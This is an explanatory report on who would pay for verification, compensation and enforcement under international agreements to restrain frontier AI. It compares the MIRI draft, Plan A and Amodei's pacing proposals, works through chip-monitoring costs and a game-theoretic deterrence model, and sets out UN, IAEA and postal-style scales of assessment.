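# Who pays for verification, compensation and enforcement in agreements to restrain AI

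## What a restraint agreement has to pay for

In a restraint agreement, states or companies agree to limit, slow or stop some kind of AI development. Most proposals target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the possible development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at every mental task. Supporters fear that developers will build such systems before anyone knows how to control them. As of December 2026, no publicly known agreement of this kind binds any state, but researchers and company executives have published designs. Carrying out any of these designs would cost money, including for inspectors' salaries, monitoring equipment in data centres and enforcement against parties that cheat. Reluctant countries may also want something in return for joining.

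Much of the expense comes from distrust. Two countries may both prefer a joint halt to a race, but each fears halting alone, and neither can see from outside whether the other has stopped. A bare promise therefore leaves both with a reason to carry on in secret. Verification, meaning the checks by which one party learns whether another is keeping the agreement, reduces that fear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause that left other countries free would last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These are rough guesses, but if they are anywhere near right, an agreement has to pay for checks between the two leaders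 and for some means of bringing in everyone else.

### Why inspectors would look at chips

Most of the checking would be of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Software is easy to copy and hide, but AI chips are physical, expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Their supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, according to the *Summary* of the same draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising another proposal, say about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another.

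Chips also give inspectors something to count. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs improve, and engineers count the arithmetic involved in floating-point operations, or FLOP. An inspector who knows what a site contains can put a ceiling on the training done there:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

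Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 1,000 would take about 23 days. Small clusters therefore matter much less than large ones, which keeps the number of sites to inspect manageable.

A fixed ceiling on FLOP permits stronger models every year, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less arithmetic. Scher and colleagues accept this and would also restrict some research, using interviews and protected whistleblowers as part of the check. This verification depends more on trained people than on hardware, so having chips that are easy to find does not reduce its cost.

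### Three forms under discussion

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, is the strictest of the three. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can pursue it safely, which could take decades. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set budgets and make decisions by unanimous consent, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under it. The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to consent. The ceiling is low enough to rule out a run the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners of any cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into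 a monitored facility. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and any facility whose chips it could not verify would have to close. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, the draft would allow sanctions and, at the extreme, targeted cyber or military operations. The draft concedes that the political will for these measures does not exist today.

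Plan A, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, would let AI development go much further. The project's *AI 2040* announcement presents the plan as a scenario it recommends rather than predicts, in which action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes rapid growth in the early 2030s, a pause in the mid-2030s once models match human geniuses, and then the release of millions of such systems. Researchers would use the pause to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results, with no single global regulator. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that such checking can remove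 the need for trust, because the parties would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and each other's initial declarations of compute. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is behind schedule. If so, someone has to fund this research well before there is an agreement to divide the cost.

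In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from companies instead of treaties. He argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but not for halting training. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, an arrangement he compares to bank supervisors working inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported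 in November that they had begun work. It also proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, though Amodei still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

Under American antitrust law, a court could treat an agreement among rival AI companies to slow down as a restriction of output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that if a court found restriction to be the agreement's only purpose, a safety motive would be unlikely to save it, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A fund through which competitors paid one another to slow down would probably face the same objection. Embedded evaluators avoid this problem because each company can admit them without consulting anyone else.

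### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China are discussing AI but have so far agreed on little that would need a budget. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had just held their first AI dialogue when President Xi visited Washington in September. The visit produced a plan for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) said the dialogue was intended to share testing methods and open a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

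Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor it.

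Competition continues alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told an audience in Shenzhen that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. On 3 December, when The Korea Times published *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the two presidents were days away from their fourth meeting of the year.

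Inside the United States the main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies promised four layers of control: they will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team test those controls, engage an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor appointed by government and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* quotes no binding duty, only an acknowledgement that the measures could later become law. None of the four layers limits how fast or how far a company may develop its models, so the accord is not a restraint agreement in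 the sense used here, though it might become the basis for one. A federal "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That puts the deadline at about the start of February 2027.

### Four costs and their possible payers

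An agreement that went beyond these arrangements would create four kinds of cost.

Administrative costs are the costs of running a joint verification body, which the parties set up to carry out or coordinate the checks. They cover staff, offices, routine inspections and data handling. In the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body would account for most of them. The draft also commits the United States and China to separate checks with their own intelligence services, which would normally be paid for from national budgets.

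Site costs arise where an inspection, conversion or destruction takes place. They include moving scattered chips into a monitored building, the cameras and sensors in that building, and the working time its operator loses while inspectors are present.

Settlement payments are money or goods owed to someone under the agreement. Compensation is a settlement payment to a state or company for giving up a capability, an asset or a future gain. Other settlement payments are rewards for membership. For example, Scher and colleagues suggest offering hesitant countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They also accept that their proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and companies that bear these losses would probably ask for compensation.

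Enforcement costs are the costs of responding to a violation or stopping outsiders from undermining the agreement. They range from the trade a country loses when it imposes sanctions to the expense of a military operation. Nobody can budget for them accurately, because their size depends on what the violator does.

Six groups could pay for any of these:

- All parties could contribute by a formula they accept on joining. Every member then has a stake in the work, including members with almost nothing to inspect.
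- The richest parties could carry most of the bill, since they can best afford it. They may expect a matching say in how the body runs.
- The inspected party could pay for what happens on its own territory. It controls much of that expense, but a heavy bill gives it a reason to declare fewer sites.
- Companies could pay a levy, a compulsory charge set by a measure such as the number of chips they own. They profit from the technology, and they would also be funding the people who inspect them.
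- Outside beneficiaries, such as foundations or states that the agreement does not bind, could give money because they too gain from lower risk. They can also stop giving.
- The violator could pay for the damage and the response. This is fair in principle, though a state that has just broken an agreement may well refuse to pay a bill under it.

The same party does not have to pay all four costs. A verification body needs roughly the same sum every year, and needs it most when relations between the parties are bad. Equipment is a large purchase at the start. Compensation has to come from someone other than the party receiving it. Enforcement may cost nothing for a decade and then require a great deal of money within weeks. A suitable payer for one of these can be a poor choice for another. For example, an AI company might reasonably buy the sensors for its own data centre, but few rivals would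 trust an inspector whose salary that company could cut.

### The example pact

A hypothetical pact illustrates these differences. Countries A and B and thirty others agree to limit the training of advanced AI. A holds 60% of the members' declared compute, B holds 20%, and the other thirty hold the remaining 20%, an average of about 0.67% each. In return for joining, the thirty receive access to compute for permitted uses.

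| Item | Amount | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Joint verification body | $500 million a year | Administrative |
| Verification equipment in data centres | $5 billion, once | Site |
| Compute access promised to the thirty | $2 billion a year | Settlement |
| Response to violations | No fixed amount | Enforcement |

The figures are invented for easy arithmetic, although the equipment cost falls within the "single-digit billions" that Rodriguez and Cox report for Plan A's initial hardware. If the members buy all the equipment in the first year, the pact costs $7.5 billion that year and $2.5 billion each year after. Over ten years, without inflation or violations, the total is $30 billion. Compute access makes up $20 billion of that, and the verification body, which people usually picture when they ask what an agreement would cost, makes up $5 billion.

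If the members divide every item by share of declared compute, A pays $300 million a year for the verification body, B pays $100 million, and the thirty pay $100 million together. That split is at least arguable. The compute access, however, was meant to attract the thirty, and under the same rule they would pay $400 million a year towards it, so the $2 billion promised would be worth only $1.6 billion to them.

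## How much verification would cost and when parties would accept it

Researchers have estimated the cost of parts of AI verification, mostly the hardware, but apparently never the total. Some of the remaining items can be roughly estimated, but others, such as the secrets a country exposes when it admits inspectors, have no market price. Even a low total would not guarantee that countries accept verification, because each compares its own share of the cost with its own benefit.

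### What the money would buy

A verification system starts with a chip register, a record of where each AI chip is and who owns it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because hidden data centres would be hard to detect. Under Plan A, as *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes it, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips would register with their government and submit to inspections, and customers would need permission to resell them.

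Tagging and recording new chips should be cheap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips and cost $200 billion in hardware, or $100,000 per chip including the equipment around it. Spending $100 to tag and record each chip would add 0.1% to that cost. Chips already in circulation are harder to account for. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, points out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that smuggling may leave even the Chinese government unsure where some of China's chips are. A government in that position could not prove its compliance even if it wanted to, and nobody can say in advance what finding the missing chips would cost.

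Inspectors are the most familiar item. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and well precedented, though they doubt how well either would work against people determined to lie. An AI audit can cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that Curl (2024) cites in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*. Permanent inspection costs far more than an occasional audit. Suppose A and B in the example pact each keep one inspector on duty day and night at each of 100 data centres. Each post takes about five people to cover, so the two countries need 1,000 inspectors. At $250,000 each for salary, travel and support, they cost $250 million a year, half of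 the pact's $500 million for its verification body.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya last updated in April 2026, gives the most detailed hardware estimates. A network tap copies the traffic on a data link without interrupting it. The operator first declares what its chips are doing. The tap timestamps the traffic and records a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data. The operator keeps the contents, and the inspector can later demand a sample and check that it matches both the fingerprint and the declared work.

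Taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, because those links carry relatively little traffic. They might be enough in principle, since every instruction and result has to cross the boundary, but an operator could hide messages in the timing or formatting of the traffic. The note therefore also considers taps on the links between chips, which carry far more data. Tapping these would cost an estimated 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's price, even with random sampling. Copper links are harder to tap than optical ones, and tapping them would probably require help from the companies that make the switches or signal equipment, and at least a year's work before manufacturing could begin.

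The Plan A figures are similar. Besides the single-digit billions of dollars for initial hardware, 80,000 Hours reports that verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Applied to a $10 billion data centre and to the projected machine of 2030, the estimates come to:

| Hardware | Share of cost | $10 billion data centre | $200 billion supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
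| Taps at the site boundary | Under 0.01% | Under $1 million | Under $20 million |
| Taps between chips | 0.2–1.5% | $20–150 million | $400 million–$3 billion |
| Plan A's verification hardware | 0.1–1% | $10–100 million | $200 million–$2 billion |

The 80,000 Hours summary does not give the devices, prices or number of sites behind the Plan A figures, but they look plausible compared with current construction spending. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Between 0.1% and 1% of that is roughly $0.7–7 billion, which suggests that the example pact's $5 billion for equipment is a reasonable order of magnitude. The comparison is loose, because the $725 billion includes things other than AI data centres and leaves out Chinese companies and sites already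 running.

Inspectors also need somewhere to examine sensitive evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that both sides have verified, which could run checks without revealing the underlying models or data to either. Baker and colleagues have small clusters in mind. They can be small because an inspector need only repeat a random sample of the declared work. If a fraction f of the work records is false and the inspector repeats n of them, then:

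chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. This calculation assumes that a false record always fails when an inspector repeats the computation it describes. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a cheat could design code and data to pass a partial repetition.

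That problem is one of several that need research and development. Baker and colleagues expect that, until there is substantial progress, a determined state could get round checks built into chips or attached to them. They suggest that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA could pay for the work. Harack and colleagues think that serious efforts could make regulation of data centres verifiable within a few years, but their summary doesn't estimate the cost of the "major investments" that some agreements would need. Research costs about the same whether two countries join or thirty-two, whereas the cost of inspectors and taps depends on how many join.

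Finally, a country that opens its data centres may expose its best models to theft, and perhaps reveal military work running on the same chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main challenges of verification. Under Plan A, companies would publish the activity of their frontier training centres in real time, including their training methods, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by auditors, because a company could misbehave for weeks between visits. Publication needs few inspectors and little special equipment, but companies and governments would have to give up most of their research secrets. Network taps that record only hashes protect those secrets but require more hardware and engineering. A design may therefore have a low hardware estimate only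 because it requires parties to disclose more.

### What existing organisations spend

Another way to estimate the cost is to look at international bodies that already exist. Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 of them, from the $10 million a year of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to the $3 billion that member states spend each year on the International Space Station. He grouped them by function and estimated what an AI organisation would need for each:

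| Function of the AI organisation | Curl's estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–$1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion |

A verification body falls under enforcing standards, and the example pact's $500 million is at the top of Curl's range for that category. The compute promised to the thirty smaller members, at $2 billion a year, is a form of benefit sharing and is towards the lower end of Curl's range for that. Verification bodies are probably cheap in general compared with organisations that distribute benefits.

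The three bodies most similar to an AI inspectorate all spend sums of this size. In the mid-2020s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, had a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year and spent over a third of it on verification. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) spent about €80 million a year. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions, spent about $130 million. These total roughly $700 million a year, about a thousandth of what the four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

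These budgets are weak guides to what AI verification would cost. They reflect what members were willing to pay, which may be less than good inspection requires. For many years from the mid-1980s, for example, members allowed the IAEA's regular budget no real growth. The budgets also leave out much spending on verification, such as national intelligence work and the records that nuclear plants keep at their own expense.

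Verifying limits on AI would also differ from nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, and a sealed container will have changed little a year later. A data centre can switch from serving customers to training a new model without any visible change, so inspectors need continuous records. Curl adds that many companies, research groups and governments develop AI, while few countries build nuclear weapons. He thinks a regulator could concentrate on the 40 or so companies able to build the most capable models, or on chips, but he sees politics as a larger obstacle than money to both. The countries that control the chip supply chain have little reason to hand that control to an international body, however large its budget.

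### When each country would pay

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the most explicit answer so far to how much a government would pay for verification. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI and continue safety research, but either could secretly resume improving its AI.

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for survival and 4 for full strategic control, which the two would share equally if both paused or both raced. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. A pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. The same method produces the other two outcomes:

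| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances and its rival fails to respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a pause to a race, and each gains 1.5 from the pause. Each would gain more by cheating successfully. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. Monitoring deters cheating when the risk of discovery makes the expected gain from cheating no greater than the gain from honest cooperation.

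Gan measures monitoring by m, the expected number of findings per month once someone is cheating. The response window, w, is the number of months in which a finding would still come soon enough to matter. For the follower's cheating, it is the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. The chance of discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), and with the values above, deterrence requires:

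m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032 to deter a secret advance. Gan sets the price of monitoring at 27 per unit of m, so each country pays about 0.86. Both accept because this is less than the 1.5 each gains. Cooperation can be sustained only while the monitoring needed for deterrence costs no more than either country gains.

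The cost of deterrence then rises each month. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause, with the total doubling every six months, so a programme that starts cheating later has more compute and catches up faster. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although neither country's AI has improved. The cost rises to 1.2 after one year and 1.8 after two. It passes the gain of 1.5 at month 18.9, after which at least one country would rather race than bear that cost.

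Halving the price of monitoring keeps cooperation supportable for as long as the model applies, which is through month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart at the end of Gan's 36-month pause is too close for a cheat to catch up first. Doubling the price rules out cooperation from the start, since the first bill would be 1.72. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, the last supportable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could begin at the baseline price, though one could at half that price.

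Gan presents these dates as illustrations. He chose the national values and the price of monitoring without evidence about any real country, and the units are not dollars. He assumes that findings are always true and public, so neither country faces a false alarm. He also fixes the leader's opportunity to cheat at 12 months. If growing compute shortens that window too, the last supportable date can fall to month 12.4. Plan A tries to prevent a breakdown from releasing years of accumulated compute by letting each side disable or destroy data centres built after the deal. Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, the two countries may race, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

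At the start of Gan's pause, monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating would catch only about 32% of cheats in time. That is enough to deter a rival that calculates as Gan assumes, but many governments would want more protection against one that does not. To catch 90% within the 12-month window, m would have to be ln(10) ÷ 12, or about 0.19. At Gan's price, that would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the country gains.

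On the other hand, Gan's price for monitoring looks high. In his baseline, a country spends more on monitoring at the start of the pause (0.86) than it would on developing AI in a full race (0.8). The hardware estimates above are around 1% of the cost of a data centre. Inspectors, joint facilities and research would add to that, but they seem unlikely to make checking AI as expensive as building it. If the published estimates are roughly right, governments could afford much better monitoring than Gan's baseline allows. Secrecy remains the difficulty, and his model leaves it out. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. A government that worries about this may refuse monitoring even if it costs almost nothing.

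### What a transfer changes

In Gan's model, each country pays its own monitoring cost up front when it accepts the agreement, and neither can pay the other. The country that gains less therefore limits how much monitoring there can be, even if the other is willing to pay for more.

Suppose that verification costs A and B 5 each, and that A gains 10 from the agreement while B gains 3. A would be 5 better off and would sign. B would be 2 worse off and would refuse, so A loses its benefit as well. Yet the agreement is worth 13 to the two countries together and costs them 10. If A pays B an amount t, the results are:

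A's net gain = 10 − 5 − t, which is positive when t is below 5

B's net gain = 3 − 5 + t, which is positive when t is above 2

Any transfer from A to B between 2 and 5 makes both countries willing to sign. A payment of 3.5 would leave each with a net gain of 1.5. Without transfers, each country's cost must be below its own gain, but with them, only the total cost must be below the total gain. If verification cost each country 7, the total cost of 14 would exceed the total gain of 13. No transfer could then help, because B would need more than 4 and A could spare less than 3.

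The same reasoning extends Gan's results. In one variation, he gives the leader 60% of strategic control in a race instead of half. The follower then gains only 1.38 from a pause while the leader gains 1.62, and the last supportable date falls to month 2.9. If the leader paid part of the follower's monitoring bill up front, the two gains would be pooled and each side's monitoring could cost up to 1.5. On Gan's figures for the shrinking window, this would move the date to about month 6, and the leader would have to pay only 0.12. The improvement is small because a payment made in advance does not reduce the follower's temptation to cheat.

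Paying in instalments would reduce the follower's incentive to cheat, since it would lose the remaining payments if inspectors caught it. But having to pay each instalment would make cooperation less valuable to the leader, which might then welcome an excuse to declare a violation and stop paying.

Instead of giving B cash, A could buy the monitoring equipment for B's data centres, or pay more than its share of the joint body's budget under whatever formula the members adopt. B would have a reason to exaggerate how much it needs. If it claimed to gain nothing from the agreement, it could ask for 5 instead of 2, and A would have trouble disproving this. A can limit the exaggeration by paying for things with an invoice, such as equipment, because their prices are easy to check, but there is no invoice for lost secrecy. If 4 of B's 5 units of cost come from secrets it fears losing, free equipment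 saves it at most 1, which is less than the 2 it needs. A would then have to add cash or some other benefit, or accept a way of checking that reveals less.

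## Dividing a joint body's budget among states

Members fund most international bodies through compulsory payments called assessed contributions. A formula called the scale of assessment divides the budget among the members. Governments can also make voluntary contributions, which they may earmark for a particular use or withdraw. In the example pact, the verification body needs $500 million a year, and A's bill could be from $110 million to $300 million, depending on the scale. The scale also affects who controls the body and how much damage one member can do by not paying.

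### The UN scale step by step

More organisations borrow the UN's formula than any other. The General Assembly revises it every three years, on the principle that members should pay broadly according to their capacity. The version for 2025 to 2027 appears in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). Take an invented country with a national income of $100 billion, foreign debts of $40 billion and a fairly poor population. The UN would work out its share as follows:

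1. The UN averages the country's gross national income over several years and converts it into dollars, normally at market exchange rates. That gives $100 billion.
2. Countries below the World Bank's high-income level deduct 12.5% of their foreign debt, as though they were repaying it over eight years. The deduction here is $5 billion, which leaves $95 billion.
3. A country whose income per head is below the average for all members gets a further reduction, equal to 80% of the percentage gap. If $95 billion works out at half the average per person, the gap is 50% and the reduction is 40%, which leaves $57 billion. Countries above the average make up the difference.
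4. No member pays less than 0.001% of the budget, no least developed country pays more than 0.01%, and nobody pays more than 22%. Other members cover whatever a ceiling removes.

The UN does the calculation twice, once with three years of data and once with six, and averages the results. If all members' incomes totaled $100 trillion, the two deductions would cut this country's share from 0.1% to about 0.057%.

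The United States pays 22.000% and China 20.004%. Japan comes next with 6.930%. The ceiling helps only the United States, which earns about a quarter of the world's income and would otherwise pay more. China's income per head is now close to the world average, so the low-income reduction no longer does much for it. On the 2025 regular budget, which the UN's *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025* reports, the American share comes to $818 million, the Chinese share to $744 million and the minimum payment to $37,200. (Peacekeeping has a separate scale, which asks more of the Security Council's permanent members.)

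A change in the scale affects every organisation that uses it. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that the current version raised China's share of the World Health Organization's assessed budget from 15% to 20%. The change came just as members were considering a general increase in fees, which China resisted.

### How inspection bodies adapt the scale

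The IAEA starts from the UN percentages and corrects for its slightly different membership. *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (IAEA, 2025) gives the arithmetic for 2026. The UN shares of the agency's members add up to 99.965%. The agency raises the largest payer, the United States, from 22% to 25% and leaves the 21 smallest at 0.001% each. The other members must cover the remaining 74.979%. Their UN shares total 77.944%, so the agency multiplies each one by 74.979 ÷ 77.944, or about 0.962. China's base rate is therefore about 19.24%, and the United States and China together owe roughly 44% of the budget.

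The agency then separates safeguards, its checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, from everything else it does. Safeguards account for €172.4 million of the €439.0 million due in 2026. For decades poorer members paid a reduced share of this part and richer members paid the difference, which the agency calls shielding. Many of the poorer members had joined for help with nuclear medicine, farming and power, and saw inspections as mainly the concern of the nuclear powers.

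In a 2000 resolution, *The Financing of Safeguards*, members agreed to phase out shielding. They sorted the shielded countries into four groups by income and set phase-out periods of 7, 12, 17 and 25 years, with the longest for the least developed. In 2026 that group still pays only 88% of its base rate. The discount is now tiny, since fifty countries at the UN's 0.01% ceiling would save about €100,000 between them. But removing it will have taken 25 years, and members of an AI agreement who offer a discount to attract poorer countries should probably expect it to last as long.

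The treaties behind the OPCW and CTBTO prescribe the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership, so their members don't have to negotiate a separate formula. The adjustment is small when nearly every state belongs. Only four UN members are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, which raises most other countries' shares by about 1%. States can also start paying for verification before a treaty takes effect. The United States and China both contribute to the CTBTO's sensor network as signatories, although neither has ratified the nuclear test ban treaty and it has not entered into force.

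The adjustment becomes large when a major economy stays out. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD, 2025) applies the UN scale to a protocol on genetically modified organisms that the United States has not joined. Brazil pays 1.411% of the UN budget but 2.164% of the protocol's, a share about 50% larger. An AI agreement that used the UN scale without the United States would similarly raise the other members' bills, and the agreement would also be worth less to them.

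### Classes, activity and payment by the leaders

China has sponsored a new AI organisation with a different funding formula, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish it, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO's purposes are cooperation, standards and wider access to AI rather than restraint, but its founders also had to decide how to divide the costs.

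Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that under Article 9 of the treaty, WAICO's Council will base each member's contribution on its class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU). The Council may also consider members' level of development and capacity to pay. The UPU has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. Each class carries a number of units, traditionally from 50 down to 1, with half a unit for the least developed countries. The price of one unit is the budget divided by the total number of units.

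Charging by class narrows the gap between what members pay. On the UN scale the largest payer contributes 22,000 times as much as the smallest, but with UPU units the ratio is about 100. If A and B each took 50 units in the example pact and the other thirty members averaged 5, the budget would be split into 250 units of $2 million each. A and B would pay $100 million each, and the other thirty would pay $300 million together. Classes are simple to run because a country's bill does not change with every revision of its statistics. But UPU members have traditionally chosen their own class, so a rich country can choose a low one.

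Magliveras finds it unclear why WAICO's founders picked the postal model. He points out that the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, so three countries might at first have to divide the whole budget. Article 9 lets WAICO take money from outside governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes.

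A joint body could also charge members by activity. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) bases its assessments on the tonnage of each member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization uses shares of international trade. Curl recommends this approach because members pay more when they benefit more from the organisation's work. The closest equivalent for AI is declared compute. But it can be hard to decide which state should pay for an activity. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are among the IMO's largest contributors because foreign owners register so many ships there. A compute scale would similarly have to count each chip towards either the country where it sits or the country whose company owns or rents it. If chips are counted by location, a state that hosts data centres for American and Chinese companies pays for their activity, though it could recover the money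 from those companies, as shipping registries do through fees.

Under Article III(5) of the MIRI draft agreement, only the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, fund the regular budget, and they set the scale of contributions themselves. The Council also appoints the technical body's director-general. Because the Council acts by consensus, either country could block a budget it disliked, and Article III provides no fallback formula for a year in which they disagree. Scher and colleagues give the two countries this power because the agreement cannot work without them, and expect that other states with leverage over AI may join the Council later. A new member would then help fund the budget and gain a veto over Council decisions.

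A draft AI treaty can also leave the question open. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith to create an agency to verify the ban, but it has no article on who would pay for that agency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no budget clause either, but its parties could give the inspections to the IAEA, which already had a budget and a scale for dividing it among its members. No equivalent body exists for AI. Settling the budget later might make the treaty easier to sign, but a state that regretted signing could then delay the agency by arguing about its budget.

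### Three scales for the example pact

Suppose A and B pay the same percentages as the United States and China do at the UN, rounded to 22% and 20%. The table compares that scale with one based on declared compute and with an equal split between the two leaders.

| Scale | A pays | B pays | The thirty pay | Average for each of the thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to pay | $110 million | $100 million | $290 million | $9.7 million |
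| Declared compute | $300 million | $100 million | $100 million | $3.3 million |
| Equal split between A and B | $250 million | $250 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Basing dues on ability to pay gives states no reason to misstate their compute, because compute doesn't affect what they owe. Governments produce national income figures for many other purposes, and a country that understated them to save on dues would also mislead its own lenders. But in this pact the thirty would pay 58% of the cost while holding 20% of the compute. At the UN, more than 190 countries and observers share that 58%, and the thirty largest contributors after the United States and China together pay only about 50% of the budget. If the thirty were mostly middle-income countries, ceilings for A and B would leave them paying far more than they could fairly afford. The negotiators would have to raise the ceilings or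 do without them.

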